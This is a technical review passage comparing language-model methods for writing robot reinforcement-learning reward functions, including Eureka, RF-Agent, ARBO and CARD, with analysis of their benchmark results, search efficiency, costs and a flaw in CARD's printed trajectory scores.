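Human feedback helped both systems on all three tasks. The gap in Elo ratings between the two versions of REvolve implies that people would prefer the human-guided policy about 57% to 60% of the time. That is a modest gain from 1,400 judgments, and the size of the gap is uncertain because there were only two random seeds.

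The human-guided version did better when people were the judges, as might be expected, but it also scored higher on the hand-written formulas, even though the automatic version was optimised for them. The comments probably helped GPT-4 identify what to change, although the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of the votes.

### Work that people do in advance

L2R moves most of the human work to before the search. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, write the reward as

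$$R(s,a)=-\sum_i w_i\, n_i\big(r_i(s,a,\psi_i)\big).$$

Each $r_i$ measures the gap between the robot's state and a target $\psi_i$, such as the gap between its current and desired torso height. The function $n_i$ turns that gap into a non-negative number, and $w_i$ is the term's weight. People write the terms, and the language model sets only the targets and weights.

People also write a form that describes how a particular type of robot can move. The form for a four-legged robot has blanks for the height and tilt of the torso, the position of each foot and the rhythm of the steps. One query to GPT-4 fills in the form, and another turns the completed form into reward settings. With this help, L2R solved 90% of 17 tasks, while a system that assembled ready-made movement skills solved 50%.

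Without the form, GPT-4's reward functions for opening a drawer often did not reward bringing the hand to the handle. The form for the robot hand starts with a line naming the object the palm should approach, so whoever wrote the form had already supplied that step.

Users can make corrections quickly because L2R's controller plans movements in real time, which lets them see each change without waiting for a training run. Four instructions were enough to get a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and moonwalk. According to the paper, however, every new type of robot body needs a new form, and a request such as "walk gracefully" is hard to express in language.

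The other systems need preparation too. Experts wrote Text2Reward's description of ManiSkill2, including ready-made functions that check whether the gripper holds an object and whether an object is still. The prompt includes advice to reward the task in stages. Some instructions also contain the success condition, such as the Stack Cube requirement that the upper cube be still and out of the gripper's grasp.

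Sun and colleagues adapted these descriptions for CARD and added a template for the reward function. CARD also needs a success flag for each trajectory, to tell good attempts from bad ones.

| Method | Human part during the search | Prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Text2Reward | Comments on videos, optional | Simulator description, advice on rewards, sometimes an expert reward |
| L2R | Further instructions, optional | Form and reward terms for each type of robot |
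| Eureka | None by default | Simulator source code, task metric |
| CARD | None | Simulator description, reward template, success flags |
| ICPL | Best and worst video in each round | Simulator code |
| REvolve | Votes and ticked comments | List of simulator variables |

### Can a method do without people?

Sun and colleagues say that CARD works without human feedback, and in one place "without human knowledge". Their comparison of four methods lists human feedback only for Text2Reward, and not for L2R, even though L2R uses hand-written terms. It is accurate to say that CARD works without human feedback, but a method that needed no people at all would have to meet several further conditions.

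Removing human feedback would mean that nobody takes part during the search for a reward function. Eureka in its default form and CARD both meet this condition because they compute their feedback from training results.

Something other than a person would also have to supply the description of the simulator. Eureka comes close, because a script extracts the relevant parts of the existing source code. CARD and Text2Reward rely on descriptions written for the purpose, but one description can serve many tasks, so the work per task falls as people reuse it. A current coding model could probably write most of such a description.

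Removing human feedback would require an existing success signal. The designers of these benchmarks wrote one for every task, but for a new task somebody has to provide it. On a real robot, that can mean installing a camera and marking a drawer with red tape. Hazra and colleagues see a chicken-and-egg problem, arguing that anyone who can write a good fitness measure could just as easily write a good reward function.

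Their own driving task supports this argument. Its fitness formula has a target speed range, a tolerance around it, hard speed limits, two distances from the planned route and a penalty for collisions, so it is about as complicated as a reward function. But the argument fails for the drawer task, because checking whether a drawer is open takes one line of code, while a reward that teaches a robot to open it takes much more. Automatic methods save the most human work on tasks like this, where success is easy to check but the check alone is hard to learn from.

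Finally, the success signal would have to capture everything the user cares about. It more or less does for pressing a button, but it did not for running, jumping or lying down, and in each case someone noticed only after watching the robot. A language model could write a stricter check, but the user would still need to look at some of the attempts that pass it, or trust a model that judges videos to review them.

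## Search that trains a policy for every candidate

If a task already has a success signal, a computer can search for a good reward function without anyone watching videos. In the most direct version, a language model writes many candidates, and the system trains a policy with each one and uses the policies' scores to choose which candidate to keep. Ma and colleagues took this approach with Eureka in 2023. Many later methods also train a policy for every candidate and differ mainly in how they choose what to try next.

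### How Eureka works

One round of Eureka goes as follows:

1. A script extracts the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot observes. GPT-4 receives this code, a description of the task and some general advice on writing rewards.
2. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs independently of one another.
3. PPO trains one policy with each program that runs, and the task metric scores the policies.
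4. The system picks the program with the best policy and summarises its training in text. The summary lists the value of each reward component and of the task metric at regular intervals.
5. GPT-4 receives this program and its summary, and writes the next 16 programs as revisions of it.

The prompt in the last step also includes instructions for interpreting the numbers. If the success rate stays near zero, GPT-4 should rewrite the whole program. If a component barely changes during training, the algorithm can't optimise it in its current form, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or drop it. In the drawer example, this would apply to an `opening` value stuck at zero.

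Ma and colleagues show one such revision, for a robot hand that has to turn an object. The first version adds the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, so the reward rises as the fingers move away. The revised version replaces this with a term that grows as the fingers get closer. It also adds a penalty for spinning the object too fast, but this penalty wrongly shrinks as the speed rises further above the limit. Before weighting, it is 1 just above the limit of 0.5 and 0.08 at a speed of 1, so the hand can avoid most of it by spinning the object faster. Eureka selects programs by the score of the trained policy, so a faulty term can remain if it does little damage.

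To save space in the prompt, Eureka shows GPT-4 only the latest selected program and its summary. Each round builds on the best program of the round before, even if an earlier round produced a better one. The search returns the best program from all rounds, but GPT-4 may have stopped working on that program several rounds before the end.

### Counting the training runs

Each search has five rounds of 16 candidates, or 80 in total. Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches per task and used the best one, which meant up to 400 training runs per task.

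Sun and colleagues count 96 queries for Eureka because they add five rounds of revision to the first drafts. In the original Eureka, the first drafts are one of the five rounds, so the 96 queries include an extra batch. Without that batch, Eureka would use about 39 times as many tokens as CARD, rather than 47. Including all five searches would raise the ratio from 39 to nearly 200.

### Results and ablations

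Ma and colleagues tested Eureka on 29 tasks, nine from Isaac Gym and 20 from Bi-DexHands. They report that its rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83% of the tasks (24 of 29). In their detailed results, they report that Eureka was better than or on par with the experts on all nine Isaac Gym tasks and 15 of the Bi-DexHands tasks. That is also 24 tasks, so the 83% seems to include ties.

They also report an average improvement of 52%, measured with a normalised score:

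$$\text{score}=\frac{F_{\text{method}}-F_{\text{sparse}}}{|F_{\text{human}}-F_{\text{sparse}}|}$$

Here $F_{\text{sparse}}$ is the result of training directly on the task metric, and $F_{\text{human}}$ is the result with the expert reward, so the expert reward scores 1. Eureka scored so high on a few tasks that they would have dominated the average, so Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3.

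The comparison is between one expert reward per task and the best of up to 400 generated ones. It shows that the search can find a better reward than the benchmark's designers wrote, but not that GPT-4 writes better rewards than an expert who could also test 400 versions.

Eureka also helped with a task that had no expert reward, spinning a pen in a simulated five-fingered hand. Ma and colleagues first used a Eureka reward to train a policy that turned the pen to random orientations. They then continued training with the same reward on the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The resulting policy spun the pen many times in a row. Policies trained on either stage alone couldn't complete a single spin, even with the same reward.

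Two ablations (experiments that remove part of a system) tested whether the feedback matters. Removing the component values from the summary lowered the score by 28.6%, with greater losses for robots with more joints and sensors. In the other, GPT-4 wrote 32 first drafts in a single round, and the best of them did worse on both benchmarks than the best program after two ordinary rounds of 16. Revising a program with feedback therefore worked better than writing the same number of fresh drafts. The experiment stopped at 32 candidates, so it doesn't show how the full five rounds compare with 80 fresh drafts.

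### Search efficiency

Search efficiency is the quality a search reaches for each candidate it trains. If $F_i$ is the score of the policy trained with candidate $i$, then the best score after $n$ candidates is

$$B(n)=\max_{1\le i\le n}F_i .$$

One search is more efficient than another if its $B(n)$ is higher at the same $n$, or if it reaches the same score with a smaller $n$. The *evaluation budget* is the largest $n$ that the search's resources allow.

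Suppose each candidate has a probability $p$ of being good enough, independently of the others. The chance of finding at least one good candidate among $n$ is $1-(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 5%, the search needs 45 candidates for a 90% chance of success. If better feedback raises $p$ to 20%, it needs only 11. Most of the methods below try to raise $p$ by showing the language model more of the results from earlier training runs.

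$B(n)$ also tends to be too optimistic. Most searches train each candidate once, so part of the winner's score may come from a lucky training run. A fair final test therefore requires training new policies with the winning reward, as Ma and colleagues did.

### RF-Agent: a tree of revisions

RF-Agent keeps all its candidates in a tree, in which the children of a program are revisions of it. To decide which program to revise next, it uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method familiar from programs that play board games. The search starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

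$$U(s)=\hat{Q}(s)+\lambda\left(\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(N_{\text{parent}}+1)}{N_s}}+v_s\right).$$

The first term, $\hat{Q}(s)$, is high if the program or its descendants scored well. $N_s$ counts how much the search has explored that branch, so the square root favours less-explored branches. The last term, $v_s$, comes from the language model's estimate of how well the reward matches the way an expert would do the task. This estimate helps early on, when nearly every candidate may score zero. The weight $\lambda$ starts at 0.4 and falls during the search, which shifts the search from less-explored branches to the best ones.

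The model then writes eight new programs from the chosen one. Two change its structure, two change only its constants, and two reuse components from high-scoring programs elsewhere in the tree. One builds on the history of revisions that led to the chosen program, and one must differ from programs on other branches.

*RF-Agent* compares this with Eureka on seven Isaac Gym tasks, with 80 candidates each. With GPT-4o-mini, RF-Agent's average normalised score was 1.70 and Eureka's was 0.63. With the stronger GPT-4o, the scores were 2.68 and 2.00. RF-Agent also did better on ten Bi-DexHands tasks, where both methods used GPT-4o-mini and 512 candidates.

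The tree search may not be the main reason RF-Agent outperforms Eureka. RF-Agent also has the model describe its design idea before writing the code and correct the description afterwards. Without these two steps, but with the tree search still in place, RF-Agent's score fell from 6.22 to 4.96 on a running task and from 22.52 to 14.64 on a robot hand task. Eureka scored 4.87 and 13.87 with the same model, so most of RF-Agent's advantage on these tasks disappeared. Newer reasoning models plan before they answer, so they might give Eureka much of the same benefit.

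### MLREF: a pool of components

Eureka and RF-Agent score whole programs. If a revision improves the `opening` term of the drawer reward but spoils `reach`, the program may score badly and the better `opening` term may be lost. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MLREF*, store components in a pool instead, so that later reward functions can reuse them separately. Each reward function is a weighted sum of components from the pool:

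$$R(s,a)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,m_k(s,a)$$

In each round, the language model proposes three revisions of the pool by adding, deleting, modifying or replacing components. The system trains a policy for each revision and merges the successful revisions. If all three score well below the best result so far, the system returns to the previous pool. This addresses Eureka's tendency to build on a bad round.

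The weights combine the language model's judgement with the correlation during training between a component's value and the task metric. This correlation can be high even if the component didn't help the robot learn. For example, `opening` rises with the success rate in any run where the robot learns to open the drawer.

Liu and colleagues report that, with about 80 training runs per method, MLREF achieved an average normalised score of 3.29 on seven Isaac Gym tasks, 25% higher than RF-Agent. On ten Bi-DexHands tasks, its average success rate was 0.708, compared with 0.664 for Eureka and 0.651 for RF-Agent, although it was best on only two. In an ablation on three tasks, MLREF kept 73% of its performance without the pool, but only 41% when the older GPT-4o replaced DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the choice of language model mattered more than the pool.

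### R²E: three roles

*R²E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives one language model three sets of instructions. As Explorer, it looks for unusual reward structures. As Guardian, it makes small changes to the best program, such as rescaling a component that is too large. As Evolver, it combines two good programs. All three roles use a shared list of the five best programs found so far.

After a first round of 16 free drafts, the second round has 12 candidates from the Explorer and two from each of the others. The Explorer's share then shrinks to zero by the fifth round. Favoring the Explorer early lowers quality somewhat at first. On a robot-hand task, its candidates averaged 4.9, compared with 18.8 for the Guardian's. But the gradual shift seems worthwhile, since the success rate for taking the cap off a pen was 0.90 with it and 0.73 with a nearly equal split in every round.

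Chang and colleagues also varied the number of rounds and the number of candidates per round, which shows how search efficiency depends on both. Higher values are better in every column.

| Rounds × candidates | Total | Running robot | Robot hand | Pen cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 16 | 16 | 4.83 | 16.6 | 0.39 |
| 5 × 4 | 20 | 6.08 | 19.1 | 0.60 |
| 5 × 8 | 40 | 6.57 | 20.9 | 0.75 |
| 3 × 16 | 48 | 5.76 | 20.6 | 0.65 |
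| 5 × 16 | 80 | 7.26 | 23.4 | 0.90 |
| 7 × 16 | 112 | 7.68 | 24.1 | 0.92 |
| 5 × 24 | 120 | 7.98 | 24.4 | 0.95 |

Five rounds of eight candidates did better than three rounds of 16 on all three tasks, with fewer candidates in total (40 rather than 48). When the budget is small, more rounds of feedback seem better than larger rounds. More rounds take longer, though, because candidates in the same round can train in parallel but rounds have to follow one another. Beyond 80 candidates, the gains are small on every task, and adding rounds no longer does better than enlarging them.

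### ARBO: an agent that reads the records

The methods described so far use fixed rules to choose which earlier programs the language model sees. Li and colleagues examined what such rules leave out, using logs from a tree search on seven Bi-DexHands tasks. Of 684 candidates, 77% neither improved on the best score so far nor appeared in a later prompt. Training these candidates took more than 500 hours of computing, at about an hour each. A low score still steers a tree search away from a branch, but the language model never saw these candidates' code, training curves or error messages again, so it couldn't learn why they had failed.

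Their own system, ARBO (Agentic Reward Black-box Optimization), keeps everything in a folder that the language model can search. A round goes roughly like this:

1. A simple schedule tells the agent either to improve the best program or to start afresh. The first five rounds are for fresh starts. After that the agent improves the best program, until 20 rounds in a row bring no progress.
2. The agent uses ordinary file and command-line tools to read whatever it considers relevant, such as old scores, the curves of single components or the error message from a crash.
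3. It writes down its diagnosis and plans for later rounds, then submits as many new programs as it likes.
4. A separate system trains a policy with each program and adds the results to the records. The agent can't start training runs itself or alter the records.

On all four tasks in the ablation, removing access to the records reduced performance more than removing the agent's own notes. The schedule also mattered, at least on the hardest of these tasks, running a simulated power grid. On that task, an off-the-shelf coding agent with the same language model and budget, but without the rest of ARBO, lost most of the gain.

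### The comparison of September 2026

Li and colleagues compared ARBO with five other methods on ten Bi-DexHands tasks. Every method used the same language model, MiniMax-M2.7, and could try up to 128 candidates per task. REvolve ran in its automatic version, without human votes. ShinkaEvolve is a general system for evolving programs and was not designed for reward functions. R* combines changes to a program's structure with separate tuning of its constants. The table gives the mean success rate over all ten tasks and the results on four of them.

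| Method | Mean of ten tasks | Closing a door | Placing an object | Stacking blocks | Underarm catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARBO | 0.918 | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.812 | 0.849 |
| Eureka | 0.792 | 0.972 | 0.527 | 0.529 | 0.676 |
| ShinkaEvolve | 0.741 | 0.775 | 0.330 | 0.917 | 0.753 |
| RF-Agent | 0.707 | 0.484 | 0.366 | 0.170 | 0.819 |
| REvolve | 0.655 | 0.606 | 0.510 | 0.323 | 0.298 |
| R* | 0.640 | 0.580 | 0.339 | 0.352 | 0.850 |

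Training directly on the success signal gave a mean of only 0.014, so nearly all of this success depends on the generated rewards. ARBO did better after 64 candidates than any other method did after 128. Li and colleagues report a 29.9% advantage over the average of the other five methods. The advantage over Eureka, the strongest of the five, is 16%.

ARBO matched Eureka on one task and beat it on the other nine, so its lead probably isn't just luck. The size of the lead is less certain. Each score is the best that a search recorded, with one training run per candidate, so the scores are biased upward, as $B(n)$ is. The table also doesn't show how much scores vary between repeated searches.

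The benefit depends on the task. In a traffic-light simulation, where vehicle delay gives feedback at every step, all the methods reached nearly the same final performance. In the power-grid task, ARBO's reward kept the grid running for the full four weeks in more test scenarios than any other method's. ShinkaEvolve's reward did so in a few scenarios, and the other methods' rewards did so in none.

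### Why Eureka beat its successors

Eureka finished ahead of RF-Agent, REvolve and R*, three later methods designed to search better than it does. RF-Agent is the best case for studying why, because several teams have compared it with Eureka on the same benchmarks.

On Isaac Gym, RF-Agent has the higher average in every comparison, but much of its lead comes from a single task, in which a robot arm opens a cabinet. Policies trained on the expert reward succeed at this task only about 11% of the time, and those trained on the task metric succeed 4% of the time or less. The normalised score divides by the small difference between these two rates, so a policy that always opens the cabinet can score 13 or more. Ma and colleagues capped such scores at 3, but the later papers did not. The last two columns give the averages without the cabinet task.

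| Comparison | Language model | Eureka | RF-Agent | Eureka, no cabinet | RF-Agent, no cabinet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *RF-Agent* | GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 1.70 | 0.83 | 1.25 |
| *RF-Agent* | GPT-4o | 2.00 | 2.68 | 1.19 | 1.34 |
| Chang and colleagues | Qwen3-Max | 1.46 | 2.15 | 1.13 | 1.26 |
| Liu and colleagues | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.14 | 2.63 | 1.64 | 1.49 |

Without the cabinet task, RF-Agent's lead is large only with GPT-4o-mini, the weakest of these models. The lead shrinks to about 12% with GPT-4o and Qwen3-Max, and Eureka is ahead with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. MLREF's 25% improvement also depends on the cabinet. Without it, MLREF averages 1.56, slightly below Eureka. Opening the cabinet reliably is an achievement, but it shouldn't count for more than all the other tasks together.

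On Bi-DexHands, Eureka's lead over RF-Agent in Li and colleagues' comparison comes almost entirely from two tasks, closing the door and stacking blocks. On the other eight tasks, the two methods have the same average success rate, 0.80. In Liu and colleagues' results, RF-Agent is ahead on both of those two tasks. Success rates on single tasks also vary widely between the studies. Eureka's rate for pouring from a kettle was 0.965 in one and 0.441 in the other. With so much variation, one search per task can't reliably rank two methods this close.

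Several differences in the setup may also have helped Eureka:

- MiniMax-M2.7 is a reasoning model, so it can plan without RF-Agent's extra prompts. The original Bi-DexHands tests of RF-Agent used GPT-4o-mini, which doesn't reason in this way.
- RF-Agent's own tests on this benchmark allowed 512 candidates. At eight per step, that is up to 64 decisions about where to search next, while a budget of 128 allows only 16. A tree search has little chance to pay off with so few decisions.
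- Li and colleagues ran Eureka with four candidates per round instead of 16, which gave it 32 rounds of feedback instead of eight. Chang and colleagues' experiments suggest that smaller rounds can make a search more efficient.
- R* has no public code, so Li and colleagues had to rebuild it from the paper. It scored zero on one of the catching tasks. Without that task its mean would be 0.71, about the same as RF-Agent's mean over all ten.

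Researchers also tend to tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. This applies to ARBO too, and no independent team has yet repeated its results. Eureka is probably about as good as its scripted successors when the language model is strong. ARBO's lead is larger and more consistent, but it would be more convincing if it held in a repeat with several searches per task.

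### The price of better search

At the prices assumed earlier, ARBO with 64 candidates costs about $159, while Eureka with 128 costs $74, because ARBO uses many more tokens per candidate. ARBO becomes cheaper if tokens cost less than about $2.70 per million. At a higher price, it would still be attractive if the main problem is waiting for training to finish.

All of these methods still train a policy for every working candidate. *RF-Agent* lists among its limitations that it "does not reduce the need for multiple RL training iterations". Its searches averaged 40 hours per Bi-DexHands task on four graphics cards.

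## CARD: checking new reward code against stored trajectories

CARD, which Sun and colleagues proposed in October 2024, tests a revised reward program on trajectories from earlier training runs before using it to train a policy. If the program fails, CARD skips the training run and requests another revision. *Knowledge-Based Systems* published the work in 2025.

CARD aims to reduce human feedback, model queries and repeated training. Automatic feedback replaces a person's comments, and the language model writes one program per round instead of 16. The test on old trajectories, called Trajectory Preference Evaluation (TPE), is meant to save training runs.

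### The Coder and the Evaluator

The Coder is a language model, GPT-4 in the main experiments. Its first prompt follows Text2Reward's. The Coder must explain what the task means and then write a function that returns the total reward and each component. If the function crashes when CARD runs it, the Coder writes a new one.

The Evaluator is an ordinary script that turns numbers into text for the Coder to read, without calling a language model. Some other systems use a model for this job. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review of the field, describes Auto MC-Reward, a system for the game Minecraft that has a separate critic to check the code and an analyser to look for the causes of failure. A model can notice problems that nobody wrote a script to detect, but each check requires another query.

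CARD's Evaluator produces three kinds of feedback:

- *Process feedback* describes a training run. It lists the average reward, episode length, success rate and value of each component at intervals during training.
- *Trajectory feedback* shows two attempts by the trained policy, the ones with the highest and lowest return, at ten sampled steps each.
- *Preference feedback* goes to the Coder when a program has failed TPE. It explains that successful trajectories should mostly earn more per step than failed ones, and shows one of each with the scores that the program gave them.

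Process feedback is much like Eureka's training summary, and CARD's prompt includes nearly the same advice as Eureka's on how to read it. Trajectory feedback adds the order of events, which an average doesn't show. For example, a robot that grips the cube late and one that drops it early could have the same average for gripping.

However, the script picks the two trajectories by their return, which is computed by the reward function that may be faulty. In the earlier cube-lifting task, where the first policy held the cube without lifting it, the two trajectories had returns of 95 and 85. Both attempts had failed in much the same way, so comparing them could give the Coder little information about how to succeed.

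### How TPE works

TPE needs a store of trajectories, each marked as a success or a failure. The new program scores every stored trajectory, and the script divides each total by the number of steps:

$$\bar R(\tau)=\frac{1}{|\tau|}\sum_{t=0}^{|\tau|-1} R(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $|\tau|$ is the length of the trajectory. If $T^{+}$ is the set of successes and $T^{-}$ the set of failures, the reward function is *order-preserving* when

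$$\min_{\tau\in T^{+}}\bar R(\tau)\;>\;\max_{\tau\in T^{-}}\bar R(\tau).$$

In other words, the worst-scoring success must still earn more per step than the best-scoring failure.

A single odd trajectory can break this strict condition. In practice, CARD accepts a program if its ordering accuracy is above 0.8. A natural measure of this accuracy is the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success scores higher.

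Suppose a new program gives these scores to three successes and three failures:

| Trajectory | Steps | Total reward | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success A | 100 | 90 | 0.90 |
| Success B | 120 | 84 | 0.70 |
| Success C | 150 | 60 | 0.40 |
| Failure D | 200 | 100 | 0.50 |
| Failure E | 200 | 50 | 0.25 |
| Failure F | 200 | 20 | 0.10 |

The program fails the strict test because C earns 0.40 per step and D earns 0.50. But only one of the nine pairs, C and D, is in the wrong order, so the accuracy is 8/9, or 0.89, and the program passes the relaxed test. If a second pair were in the wrong order, the accuracy would be 0.78 and the program would fail.

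The script divides by length because successful episodes often end early, which leaves less time to collect reward. If it used total reward in this example, D would score higher than all three successes, the accuracy would be 6/9, and the program would fail.

CARD collects 100 trajectories per round. If half of them are successes, there are 2,500 pairs of one success and one failure, and a few odd trajectories barely affect the accuracy. If only five are successes, there are 475 pairs, and one success that scores below every failure puts 95 of them in the wrong order. This lowers the accuracy to exactly 0.8, which isn't enough to pass.

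TPE has no pairs to compare until some policy has solved the task at least once, and on a hard task, reaching that first success may be most of the work. It also has no pairs if every stored attempt succeeded, though by then the search has probably succeeded too.

Scoring the stored trajectories takes little computing. One hundred episodes of 200 steps require 20,000 evaluations of the reward function, while training on the cube task takes a million simulation steps plus the updates to the neural network.

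*Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* distinguishes several levels of evidence about a reward program, including whether it runs, whether it expresses the intended task, and whether a policy trained on it behaves as intended. CARD's execution check covers the first. TPE gives some evidence about the second but none about the third, because no policy has yet learned from the program.

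### One search on the cube task

Sun and colleagues print the four programs from a search on the cube task with three rounds of revision. Each program's reward is the sum of a penalty for the distance between gripper and cube, a penalty for large movements, a reward for holding the cube and a reward for lifting it. The fifth column gives the lifting reward per step once the cube is 20 centimetres up.

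| Program | Distance weight | Movement weight | Holding | Lifting, at target height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | −0.5 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| First revision | −2.0 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Second revision | −1.0 | −0.05 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Third revision | −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

The search went as follows:

1. CARD trained a policy with the first draft. It held the cube but didn't lift it to the target height.
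2. The Coder received process and trajectory feedback and correctly concluded that the robot had learned to grip but not to lift. It replaced the all-or-nothing bonus for lifting with a reward proportional to height.
3. The first revision failed TPE. A successful trajectory scored −1.64 per step and a failed one −0.17. CARD skipped the training run and sent preference feedback.
4. The Coder halved both penalties and multiplied the lifting reward by five.
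5. The second revision failed TPE too, with −0.82 per step for the success and −0.08 for the failure. CARD again skipped training, and the Coder wrote the third revision.

The search therefore trained only one policy.

GPT-4 kept all four terms, although the prompt advises rewriting the whole reward function if the success rate stays near zero. Its change to the lifting term was still an improvement, because the robot now earns some reward for raising the cube part of the way. But GPT-4 made the term too small. According to a comment in the first revision, lifting should now count for more than gripping, yet at the target height the reward is 0.4 for lifting and 0.5 for gripping. In the first draft, the reward for lifting at that height was 1.0.

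Sun and colleagues used two rounds of revision in their main experiments and present the second revision as CARD's result for this task. With two rounds, CARD returns that program without checking it with TPE. The printed search includes a third round, which shows that the program would have failed the check.

### A problem with the printed scores

The scores in this example can't be right for a robot that lifts a cube. The successful trajectory had a total reward of −170.08 under the first revision and exactly half that, −85.04, under the second.

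Let $P$ be the total of the two penalties under the first revision, $L$ the total lifting reward and $G$ the total reward for holding the cube. The second revision halves the penalties, multiplies lifting by five and leaves holding unchanged, so

$$P+L+G=-170.08,\qquad \tfrac{1}{2}P+5L+G=-85.04.$$

Subtracting half of the first equation from the second gives $4.5L+0.5G=0$. Neither $L$ nor $G$ can be negative, so both are zero. According to the program, the robot never held or raised the cube in an attempt marked as a success. The size of the penalties implies that the gripper was around 75 centimetres from the cube on average. GPT-4's analysis missed this and described the lifting reward as arriving in the last steps.

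The way these reward functions get their data may explain it. On ManiSkill2, the reward function receives only the action as input. It reads the positions of the gripper and cube, and whether the robot is holding anything, from the running simulator. To score an old trajectory, a script has to restore the simulator to each recorded state. Otherwise, the reward function combines old actions with positions from some other moment.

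It is also unclear where the successful trajectory came from. At this point CARD had trained only one policy, and GPT-4 described the success rate in that training run as consistently zero.

If the scores came from a wrongly restored simulator, the two programs can't be judged by their failure on TPE. This is one search on one task, so the fault may not have affected the others. It is less likely on Meta-World, where the reward function receives the recorded observation directly. Even there, CARD's door-unlocking program reads the goal position from the running simulator, and a script would need to restore that position because the door starts in a different place each time.

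Anyone who builds a check like this can test it with little computation by rescoring a stored trajectory with the reward code used in its original run. The result should match the return recorded during that run.

### When the first check happens

Sun and colleagues' text differs from the pseudocode in their appendix on when CARD first applies TPE. In the text, as in the printed search, CARD trains a policy with the first draft of the reward code, gives the Coder the results and applies TPE to the revision.

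The pseudocode also begins by training a policy with the first draft, but it then applies TPE to that draft. If the draft passes, CARD trains with it again, and the Coder receives results only from the second run. If the draft fails, the Coder receives preference feedback but not the results of the first run.

The order in the text makes more sense, and the pseudocode probably contains a mistake. With two rounds of revision, TPE lets CARD skip at most one training run if CARD follows the order in the text. The pseudocode allows it to skip two, but one of those would only have repeated an earlier run.

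Both versions return the last program the Coder writes. Unlike Eureka, CARD never trains with this program during the search, so it has no score to compare with earlier programs' scores.

### Results on 12 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested CARD on six Meta-World tasks, such as opening a drawer and sweeping a puck into a hole, and six ManiSkill2 tasks, such as turning on a faucet and pushing a swivel chair. They used Xie and colleagues' training settings for every method and evaluated each final reward by training five policies with different random seeds.

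CARD's rewards did about as well as the expert-written ones or better on 10 of the 12 tasks, and clearly better on three of those 10. The expert rewards did better on the remaining two. On most tasks, CARD's rewards also matched or outperformed the other generated rewards, including those from Eureka's much larger search.

These are good results for three programs per task, but many of the tasks don't need much searching. On the same two benchmarks, the rewards Xie and colleagues generated without feedback matched or beat the experts' on 76% of tasks, compared with 83% for CARD. The two studies used different versions of GPT-4 and different sets of tasks, so the gap is weak evidence of how much the revisions helped.

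The five seeds also measure only the variation that comes from training. CARD's error rates suggest that Sun and colleagues ran one search per task, so the results don't show how much a second search would differ. In the key-and-door puzzle that Wang and colleagues studied, the choice of reward draft mattered far more than the training seed. If the same is true of some of these tasks, repeating the experiment could easily produce a count other than ten.

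### Door Unlock

Unlocking a door was the Meta-World task on which CARD used the most tokens, and the only one on which any of its programs crashed. Sun and colleagues print CARD's final program for this task next to one from Text2Reward.

Text2Reward's program gives a bonus of 100 when the lock reaches its goal position, but it tests for this with cosine distance. That measures only the angle between the two positions, as seen from the origin of the simulator's coordinates. The program accepts any angle below about eight degrees, so a lock 80 centimetres from the origin can be 11 centimetres from its goal and still trigger the bonus. The robot might then collect 100 points per step with the door still locked.

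CARD's program measures ordinary distance and gives 10 points when the lock is within five centimetres of its goal. It also gives up to 1 point per step for keeping the gripper close to the lock and half open. This avoids the mistake with the angle but introduces two others. The program has no term for how far the lock has turned, so the robot gets no sign of progress between reaching the lock and nearly finishing. It also gives the 10 points only if the gripper is partly open, so pushing the lock round with closed fingers would solve the task but earn no bonus.

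Text2Reward's program does reward partial progress, with a penalty that shrinks as the lock approaches its goal. The best reward would combine this penalty with CARD's way of measuring distance. Someone who reads both programs can quickly see this, but it isn't visible in CARD's feedback, which contains only numbers from CARD's own programs.

A bonus of 10 makes it easy for a program to pass TPE, because only trajectories that reach the goal receive it. Passing therefore doesn't show that the program will guide an untrained robot to the goal.

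### More rounds and other models

Sun and colleagues also varied the kinds of feedback and the number of rounds, and tested GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4. A third round of revision made the results worse on two tasks.

This may be because CARD replaces its current program each round and cannot go back to an earlier one. If the second revision is good and the third and last is bad, CARD outputs the bad one. Eureka avoids this by keeping the best program from all rounds.

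If each of three programs has a 50% chance of being good, a search that trains with all three and keeps the best succeeds 88% of the time, while one that returns the third succeeds 50% of the time unless the revisions improve on the earlier programs. CARD therefore depends heavily on the quality of its feedback.

Revisions may matter less with newer models, as Wang and colleagues' results on grid puzzles suggested. If the first draft is usually good enough, it might be best to train with it straight away and revise it only if the policy fails.

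### Where the saving comes from

As Tayal and colleagues say, CARD refines reward code without training a policy in every round. In a search with two rounds of revision, however, this makes little difference to the total number of training runs. The first draft always needs a run, and the last program gets one only after the search ends, so TPE can save only the run in between.

The table uses Sun and colleagues' training times to estimate how many GPU hours the search would take for all 12 tasks together.

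| Search | Training runs per task | GPU hours, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka, 96 programs | 96 | 1,277 |
| One program per round, no TPE | 2 | 27 |
| CARD, if TPE saves a run on every task | 1 | 13 |

Even if TPE avoided a training run on every task, it would account for only about 1% of the difference between Eureka and CARD. The rest comes from writing and testing fewer programs. Sun and colleagues' tables give the tokens per search and the hours per training run, but not how many runs TPE avoided, so its true share may be lower.

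Training the final policies takes the same amount of compute either way. *Foundation-Model-Assisted Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning* counts this compute separately from that of the search, which is smaller here. Training five policies for each of the 12 tasks takes about 67 GPU hours.

Similarly, CARD used fewer tokens than Eureka mainly because it made fewer queries. Eureka used about 47 times as many tokens as CARD and made 32 times as many queries. Per query, Eureka used about 6,900 tokens and CARD about 4,700, a ratio of less than 1.5. TPE doesn't reduce the number of queries, because the Coder writes a new program whether the previous one passed or failed.

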